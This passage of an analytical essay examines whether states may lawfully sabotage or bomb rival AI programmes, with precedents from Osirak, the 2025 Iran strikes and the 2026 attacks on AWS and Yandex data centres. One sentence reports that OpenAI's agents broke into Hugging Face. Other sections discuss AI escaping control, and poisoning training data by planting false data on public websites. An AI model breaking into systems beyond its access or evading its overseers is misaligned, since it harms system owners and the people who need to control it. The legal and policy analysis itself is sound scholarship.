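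Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to building superintelligence. They accept that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder, with talks between the steps, is safer than secret projects and sudden panic. This is plausible, but they compare MAIM only with an uncontrolled race. Their case would be harder to make against a negotiated halt, or a race in which both sides had promised not to attack. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under a halt, though they work for MIRI, which favours a halt.

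*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may make networks so hard to penetrate that covert sabotage stops working. States could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later tried to put numbers on the dispute. Assuming that the United States is ahead, he gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. These are personal guesses, but they are useful because readers can substitute their own. Someone who thinks China has only a 20 per cent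 chance of carrying out effective sabotage gets about 8 per cent.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each country would also gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue similarly in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should be able to survive the transition to advanced AI, whoever develops it first.

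Mazarr's approach would be much less provocative, and it suits a gradual transition. But it would not slow anyone down, so it offers little to people who mainly fear that a company will lose control of a superintelligence. It also conflicts directly with MAIM, because Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend data centres, while Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid such hardening. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice and China believed in MAIM, Chinese planners might conclude that they had to act before the hardening was finished.

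For now, neither government seems to be planning for such a moment. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. These perceptions could change quickly, though. *We're all going to die?* reports that China's state security minister has described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure.

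### Corn and Jensen's argument for lawful sabotage

Corn and Jensen asked in their Lieber Institute article whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They do not recommend it. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Chinese AI research is neither a use of force nor an imminent armed attack, so the United States cannot claim self-defence.
2. The research is usually not unlawful intervention either, so the United States normally cannot justify sabotage as a countermeasure. The operation has to be lawful on its own.
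3. Corrupting data is unlikely to amount to force, so it does not need the justification of self-defence.
4. It is intervention only if it coerces China on a matter reserved to China. Whether the data are public or private may affect the second question but not the first. What counts for coercion is the result the United States intends.
5. No rule forbids sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage as such. A carefully limited operation that is neither force nor coercion is therefore lawful.

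The third step depends on how states decide what counts as force. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) names Australia, Estonia, France and the United States among those that look mainly at an operation's consequences. By this standard, an operation that only makes a model less accurate is mild, while one that starts a fire in a data centre is serious. Some cases in between are less certain. France does not rule out that a cyber operation without physical effects could be force, and the Netherlands says the same of one with very serious financial or economic effects. The loss of a training run that cost billions might come close to that level.

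The fourth step is the weakest, because spoiling the data can take away China's choice to build the model, and on the broader view of coercion, taking away that choice is coercive even without a demand. Corn and Jensen can reply that a small setback leaves China free to continue. But a setback that small does little for American security, and it becomes harder to deny that the operation is coercive as its effect grows.

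### If sovereignty is itself a rule

The fifth step assumes that an operation breaks no other rule of international law if it is neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention. If the African Union's strict view of sovereignty is right, American agents would break international law merely by entering a Chinese system without permission, and Corn and Jensen's argument would fail.

Kurosaki, who expects this view to prevail, notes in his Lawfare article that a custom needs support among the states whose interests it especially affects. Both sides can cite that condition, because those states include the usual victims of hacking as well as the states with large intelligence services, which have not accepted the rule.

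Under the Tallinn approach, which is based on damage or lost function, a saboteur who makes a model fail completely has probably violated China's sovereignty, but one who makes it 2 per cent less accurate might not have. Corn and Jensen's conclusion largely holds only under the British view, and not even then if the operation is coercive.

A saboteur could avoid the problem of entry by leaving false data on public websites outside China for Chinese developers to collect themselves. That would make it harder to argue that the operation violated Chinese sovereignty. But the false data could also corrupt American and European models, because their developers collect data from the same websites. A corrupted model may also behave unpredictably, which could defeat the purpose of the sabotage if the original worry was that the rival's AI might escape control.

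### Why a public threat is harder to defend

Even if Corn and Jensen's argument is correct, it does not support MAIM. The sabotage they consider lawful is done quietly and without demands, but a deterrent works only if the rival knows about it. Once a state tells a rival to stop an AI project or suffer sabotage, it has made the kind of demand that extortion requires, on a matter the rival may normally decide for itself.

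Threatening to take the upper steps of the ladder may also be unlawful, because the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A public threat to destroy any data centre where a recursion begins would therefore probably breach the Charter, even if it were never carried out.

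Rehman and his colleagues call MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, as norms did when nuclear deterrence became respectable. That may happen, since customary international law develops from what states do and accept as law. Until then, a government that claimed self-defence against a training run would be relying on a rule that does not exist.

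### Whether a dangerous AI programme breaches the duty to prevent harm

A's legal position would be better if B had broken an obligation first. The most likely one is the duty to prevent significant harm across borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms in Washington State. In the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, the International Court of Justice said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

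This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must make a serious effort to prevent the harm but does not guarantee that it will never happen. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on hazardous activities, under which the host state should require authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states that may be harmed. The articles are not a treaty, though parts of them reflect existing law.

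The articles cover even a low probability of disastrous harm, so B could not dismiss a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe from superintelligence as too small to matter. However, they apply only to harm caused through physical consequences. An AI-designed epidemic would clearly qualify and a wrecked power station probably would too, but an economic or military disadvantage would not. The duty therefore does not cover A's fear that B will dominate it peacefully.

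B would breach the duty if it imposed no controls on a laboratory training a system with a serious risk of escape. It could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But if B required tests, outside evaluators and a plan for shutting the system down, it might have met the duty even though some danger remained. States have not agreed what counts as adequate care with frontier AI, so A would be judging B by A's own standard.

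The duty also does not give A a veto. Under the Commission's articles, B may go ahead if consultations fail, provided it takes A's interests into account.

### What leaves the reserved domain

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice said that whether a matter belongs to a state alone depends on the development of international relations. A matter can therefore leave the *domaine réservé* as states accept obligations about it. The duty of prevention partly removes AI from that domain. State B may no longer let a laboratory ignore serious risks to other countries, but it may still decide whether to have a frontier programme.

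This affects what A may demand. If A presses B to assess a training run and share the results, it is asking for something B may already owe, but if it presses B to abandon the run, it is still interfering in B's own decision, unless no precaution short of stopping would be adequate. MIRI's leaders believe that no lesser precaution would be adequate, but they would have to persuade a court of this with evidence, and sincere fear would not be enough.

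Even if this argument succeeded, it would answer only the charge of intervention. Sabotage might still violate B's sovereignty or count as a use of force. A could try to justify a non-forcible operation as a countermeasure, but sabotage fits those rules badly. A countermeasure should, as far as possible, let the other state resume its rights once it complies. Interrupting a training run might meet that condition, since B could restart it, but destroying the model would not. A must also normally announce its decision and offer to negotiate. The Commission's articles allow urgent measures without this notice and offer, and Britain says that it need not always give warning before it responds to a cyber operation. Neither exception would help A much if it had been preparing the sabotage for a year.

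### Whether necessity could excuse sabotage

If B has broken no obligation, A could still plead necessity, as Hungary did unsuccessfully over its dam on the Danube. The 1967 wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is a better precedent for A. The Liberian-registered tanker ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards Cornwall. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn off the remaining cargo, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later cited the case in explaining necessity. The case differs from sabotage of an AI project, however, because the ship was already wrecked, the oil was visible, and the bombs fell on no state's territory.

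A would have more trouble with each condition. It could not call sabotage the only way to avert the danger if diplomacy, export controls or better defences might work, even if they were slower or more expensive. B would say that its AI programme is vital to its security, and so an essential interest that A may not seriously impair. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation. This would be a serious obstacle for the United States or China, because each has helped create the race that makes the other's programme dangerous.

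The Commission accepts some uncertainty about a future peril, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. This test is much stricter than the inequality. In the invented example, A gained on average from sabotage when it saw a 40 per cent chance that B was close, but a judge would be unlikely to consider the danger clearly established when A itself thought there was probably none.

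A plea of necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would at most excuse sabotage that falls short of aggression. Even if the plea succeeded, A might still owe compensation for the damage. To make the plea, A would have to admit that it carried out the operation, which the states behind Stuxnet have never officially done.

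## Armed attacks on nuclear sites and data centres as precedents

No publicly known armed attack has aimed to stop frontier AI development. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites to keep other countries from building weapons. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have struck commercial data centres since March 2026, but those strikes came during wars and had other aims. Anyone predicting the legal or practical outcome of a strike on an AI laboratory has to argue from these cases.

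### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted IAEA inspections of the reactor.

Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. It said that Iraq wanted the reactor for bombs and had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and that diplomacy had failed. The reactor was due to start within months, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was therefore arguing that this was the last safe moment to strike, not that Iraq was about to attack.

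The Council unanimously rejected the claim. In Resolution 487 it strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, affirmed Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear technology and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted in favour, though its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government found a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Under her reasoning, which the resolution does not adopt, a strike could be lawful once those means run out.

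### Whether the raid slowed Iraq's weapons effort

*Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources to challenge the claim, often made by politicians, that Osirak proves bombing works. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret programme to enrich uranium instead, a technically harder and slower route that inspectors were not watching. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the effort.

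Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid. Much of what he later said about Iraq's weapons proved wrong, so his testimony is doubtful, but Braut-Hegghammer's account also indicates that the programme grew after the raid.

Defenders of the raid can say that Saddam might have started a secret programme anyway, and would then have had a working reactor as well. Nobody can rule this out. They can also cite Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007 and the government is not known to have built another. Bombing seems to work better against a state that lacks the money or determination to start again, and the United States and China have plenty of both.

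### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, hitting nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a site near Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths.

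Israel's legal arguments were that Iran was so close to a bomb that the threat was imminent, and that the two countries were already in an armed conflict because Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024. The United States said it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel.

The available evidence weakened the argument from imminence. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan notes that the US director of national intelligence testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The IAEA had no proof of a systematic weapons effort either. The argument from an existing conflict avoids this problem, but it treats exchanges of fire many months apart as one continuous war. If governments accepted that, any two rivals that had once exchanged missiles could bomb each other's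 laboratories years later without a new justification.

Other governments were divided. Russia, China and many Arab and Muslim-majority countries condemned the strikes. The G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Emmanuel Macron shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. The Security Council, which had unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, adopted no resolution on these attacks.

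A future attacker could cite that silence, but it would be weak evidence of a new legal rule. Governments that sympathised with Israel mostly spoke about the danger from Iran and avoided saying that states may bomb a weapons programme before any attack is near. Khachatryan thinks that vague or supportive Western statements about the larger American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026 legitimise force against "anticipated capability development, assessed by the striking state alone". He sees no natural limit to this reasoning, which would apply equally to data centres and centrifuge plants.

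Estimates of what the June strikes achieved range from months to many years:

| Who gave the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Sites "obliterated" |
| Leaked early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months' delay |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Some enrichment possible again within months |
| Pentagon, in July 2025 | A delay of one to two years, probably nearer two |
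| CIA director John Ratcliffe | Years to rebuild key facilities |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |

Some of these estimates are compatible, because they measure different things. Iran could need years to rebuild its plants and still need only months to enrich some uranium at a surviving or hidden site. Before the attack it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors lost access and could not confirm where the stock was. Because war resumed eight months later, no one can measure how long the June strikes alone would have delayed Iran.

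### What Iran's drones hit in the Gulf

Iran responded to the February 2026 campaign by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American bases. On 1 March, its drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which have separate buildings, power and cooling so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, more than this design can withstand. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Three large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service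 Careem reported disruptions.

The damage lasted much longer than a typical cloud outage. On 30 April, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted and Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

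Bahrain may have suffered another attack in the meantime. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on 21 July to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles. Nobody had independently verified the claim.

The Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site in March because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. That explanation covers only the Bahrain site, which no drone hit directly. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage there to debris from a drone that had been shot down. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. *Clouds of war* (2026),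 from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found no public information on whether these data centres directly contributed to military operations.

Nothing suggests that Iran wanted to slow AI research. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) describes a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain, in which Iran also attacked refineries and tourist attractions. Iran came closest to singling out frontier AI in April, when it threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre connected with OpenAI. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran did not carry out the threat.

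In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. The attack may have slowed Yandex's AI development as a side effect. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 processors, which are hard for Russia to replace because of export controls. The long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain, and Yandex is not a frontier developer.

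### When a data centre is a lawful target

Lawyers separate the rules on when a state may start using force (*jus ad bellum*) from the rules on how anyone may fight once a war has begun (*jus in bello*). The rules on fighting bind both sides, whoever started the war. A state acting in lawful self-defence can still commit a war crime by bombing a hospital, and an aggressor's strike on a military target can comply with the rules on fighting even though starting the war was illegal.

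Iran could claim self-defence against the United States and Israel. To use force on Emirati or Bahraini territory, it would need a further argument, for example that those governments had let American forces launch attacks from there. Even then, it would have to justify each target.

According to UNIDIR, an object becomes a military target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that serves banks can therefore lose its protection if an army also uses it. The attacker must still take precautions and obey the rule against excessive civilian harm.

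UNIDIR says an attacker must assess the military advantage of an attack without considering backup systems elsewhere. This makes the test easier to apply, since an attacker rarely knows what backups exist. But the result seems odd if an army can move its work to another country within minutes. Destroying the building would then disrupt civilians for months and gain very little, which should at least count against the attack when the attacker weighs civilian harm.

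A laboratory training a commercial model would not become a lawful target merely because its country was at war. If the government planned to use the finished model to choose targets, however, the data centre could qualify because of its purpose, which in law means its intended future use. The United States takes a broader view, claiming that armies may also attack objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as important export industries. A profitable AI company might then qualify because of the taxes it pays, though most other states reject the US view.

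Cloud computing could also draw in countries that are not fighting. UNIDIR warns that an army may depend on data centres in neutral states, and that its enemy may want to attack those centres. Such an attack would be a use of force against a new country, so the rules on when a state may resort to force would apply again.

In peacetime, the test for targets does not by itself permit an attack, because the attacker first needs a right to use force. Even a lawful strike on the Amazon sites would therefore be no precedent for bombing a laboratory in a country at peace.

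### Imminent, pre-emptive and preventive self-defence

Governments use these three words inconsistently. The differences lie in what the other side has decided and how much time is left.

An attack is imminent when it is about to happen. The classic statement of this standard comes from the *Caroline* dispute, which began in 1837 when British forces from Canada destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

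Pre-emptive self-defence here means using force to stop an attack that an enemy has already decided on but that may be weeks away, when waiting would lose the last good chance to stop it. Britain, the United States and Australia interpret "imminent" broadly enough to cover some such cases. Many other governments do not accept this interpretation.

Preventive self-defence is the use of force against a danger that may arise later, before anyone has decided to attack. The Osirak raid was preventive, as was much of what the Bush administration called "pre-emption" in 2002. Few states accept preventive self-defence as lawful.

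Suppose state B is training a model that will be finished in three weeks, and state A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model will be able to disable A's missile-warning system. If A knows nothing more, a strike would be preventive, because B has not decided to attack and the model will probably be unable to disable the system.

If A's spies obtain a copy of an order from B's leaders to use the model against the warning system as soon as training ends, A has a case for a pre-emptive strike. After three weeks B could copy the model to dozens of bases, so this may be A's last chance to stop it. The case is still weaker than it would be against a conventional weapon, because A has evidence of B's intent but estimates only a 10 per cent chance that the model will be capable of the attack. B's attack becomes imminent when B has a working model and is about to give it the command.

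The categories are hard to apply if A mainly fears that B will lose control of the model, because B's leaders would not intend an attack and an accident is not clearly an armed attack by B. Some governments, including the American one, claim a right to act against terrorists in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. These governments might extend this claim to an escaped AI that was attacking their networks, though by then bombing the original data centre might achieve nothing.

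In 2004 a panel of former officials appointed by the UN secretary-general proposed that a government with good evidence of a serious but not imminent danger should take that evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. The Council would then make the decision instead of the threatened state, but if B is a permanent member, it can veto the resolution.

### The argument that waiting would be too late

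In a March 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not agreed to the ban and at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant enforcement by states under an international agreement, not violence by individuals. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty puts much the same idea into legal text.

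The usual law of self-defence is based on the assumption that a defender can see an attack coming and still respond. Yudkowsky expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone, perhaps without warning, so he thinks there would be no later chance for self-defence. Even if he is too certain, a rule that requires states to wait until a danger is visible will fail if the danger becomes irreversible first. Israel reasoned similarly about loading fuel into the Osirak reactor.

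Some supporters cited the Osirak raid as a precedent, and critics replied that it was unlawful and that no treaty had sanctioned it. Nuclear weapons also spread far less than many experts had feared in the 1960s, even though governments never signed an agreement to bomb those suspected of building reactors. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because deterrence can restrain a state that has a bomb but may not restrain an AI that nobody controls.

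Errors would be common even with good intelligence. In an invented example, 100 large training runs are under way and five are truly dangerous. Intelligence services correctly flag 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones:

- dangerous runs flagged: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- harmless runs flagged: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

About 70 per cent of the strikes would hit harmless projects. If on-site inspectors reduced the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 80 per cent of the strikes would hit dangerous ones. Good evidence therefore matters more than willingness to strike, and it is hardest to get in a country that refuses inspection.

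A state can attack a site on evidence that later looks doubtful. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying that a soil sample contained a chemical used to make nerve gas. The evidence soon looked much weaker, and Sudan had lost a major source of medicines. A factory that makes medicines can also make poison, so its purpose is hard to judge from outside. A data centre's purpose is even harder to judge, because the same chips can run a chatbot or an experiment in AI self-improvement.

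A government losing a commercial or military race could, in bad faith, call its rival's best laboratory an existential danger, and the claim would be hard to refute without access to the laboratory. Yudkowsky's condition that enforcement rest on an international agreement would reduce the risk of such abuse if many countries had to approve each strike, but MIRI's draft does not require that.

Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain would accept even frequent errors to prevent it. But if the chance is 1 per cent, a policy that leads to repeated bombing of harmless sites in nuclear-armed countries could easily cause more catastrophes than it prevents. Waiting until the imminence test is met may mean acting too late against this kind of danger, but it does not follow that a single frightened government should replace the test with its own judgement.

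### How data centres differ from reactors

Osirak was one large building that French engineers and IAEA inspectors knew well. Data centres are also hard to hide, and UNIDIR compares the largest to small cities. But an inspector can use a reactor's power, fuel and running time to estimate how much plutonium it could make, while a satellite picture of a data centre shows the site's size and cooling and almost nothing about what the chips are computing.

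Iraq had one such reactor and never rebuilt it. A leading AI developer has several clusters and can rent more. If B trains a model on four equal clusters with 60 days to go, and A destroys one, B can in principle continue at three quarters of the speed and finish in 80 days. To delay B by six months, A would have to destroy three of the four:

60 ÷ 0.25 = 240 days, a delay of 180

This assumes that B can move the work freely and has no replacements. More than six months after the March strikes, Amazon was still replacing damaged infrastructure in the Emirates, though it was working in a war zone. Russia's A100 chips may be harder to replace than the buildings. A strike would therefore delay a country under export controls much longer than the United States.

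Civilians depend on data centres more directly than they did on Osirak, which was not yet running when it was attacked. A cluster used only for training serves no bank or hospital, so a precise strike on it might affect few people outside the developer. But developers often use the same sites to train models and serve customers, and an attacker may not know which halls are used for which purpose.

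The largest difference is that a developer can copy a model. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second they would reach another country in:

(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A saved state from which the developer can resume training takes up several times as much space as the model's weights alone, so copying it might take a few hours. Amazon's customers permanently lost only data that they had not stored elsewhere, and a frontier developer that expected an attack would be unlikely to keep its only copy in one building. A strike during training may destroy chips and delay the developer, but a strike after training leaves the model intact unless it hits every copy. Iran's enriched uranium posed a milder version of this problem, since Iran could move it out of a plant before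 an attack but could not copy it.

An attacker therefore has the strongest practical reason to strike before the model exists, when the attacker knows least about the danger and has the weakest legal case.

### Rules for the time before war

Lubin proposes using law, rather than bombing, to constrain states earlier, while they are preparing for war. He would develop *jus ante bellum*, a body of law on such preparation, alongside the rules on starting and fighting wars. It would cover developing arms, placing forces and capabilities in advance, gathering intelligence, and training soldiers.

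Lubin wants the law to be able to hold states, and perhaps individuals, responsible for engineers' peacetime decisions that lead to unlawful killings in war. He illustrates the need with an invented drone fleet called Emberstrike. Its engineers train it in peacetime on data from rural battlefields, and an army then sends it into a city. It mistakes people repairing rooftop aerials for fighters, and produces so many alerts that commanders approve unlawful strikes without properly checking them.

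Some existing rules apply before a war. One is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. Lubin finds it weak in practice because the United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined the protocol, and only a handful of the 174 states that have joined publicly acknowledge carrying out such reviews. It is also unclear whether the duty covers software that is not itself a weapon. He suggests that governments could negotiate a new treaty for military AI, or that lawyers could read existing duties more broadly, but he does not prescribe one remedy.

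The proposal would only partly help with a laboratory like B's. It concerns preparation for war, so it would apply to a commercial frontier model mainly when an army adopted it. Lubin mostly worries about violations of the laws of war, not about an AI that escapes everyone's control. A weapons review also leaves the judgement to the state building the weapon, which would not reassure a rival considering an attack.

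The same protocol has a more immediate use for data centres like Amazon's, because it tells states to avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. Lubin notes that this duty applies in peacetime, when most infrastructure is built. UNIDIR asks whether the duty now requires governments to keep military and civilian computing physically apart. That would be expensive, because armies use commercial clouds to share their enormous capacity. But if military work ran in its own buildings, an enemy would have much less excuse for destroying the servers that banks and hospitals use.
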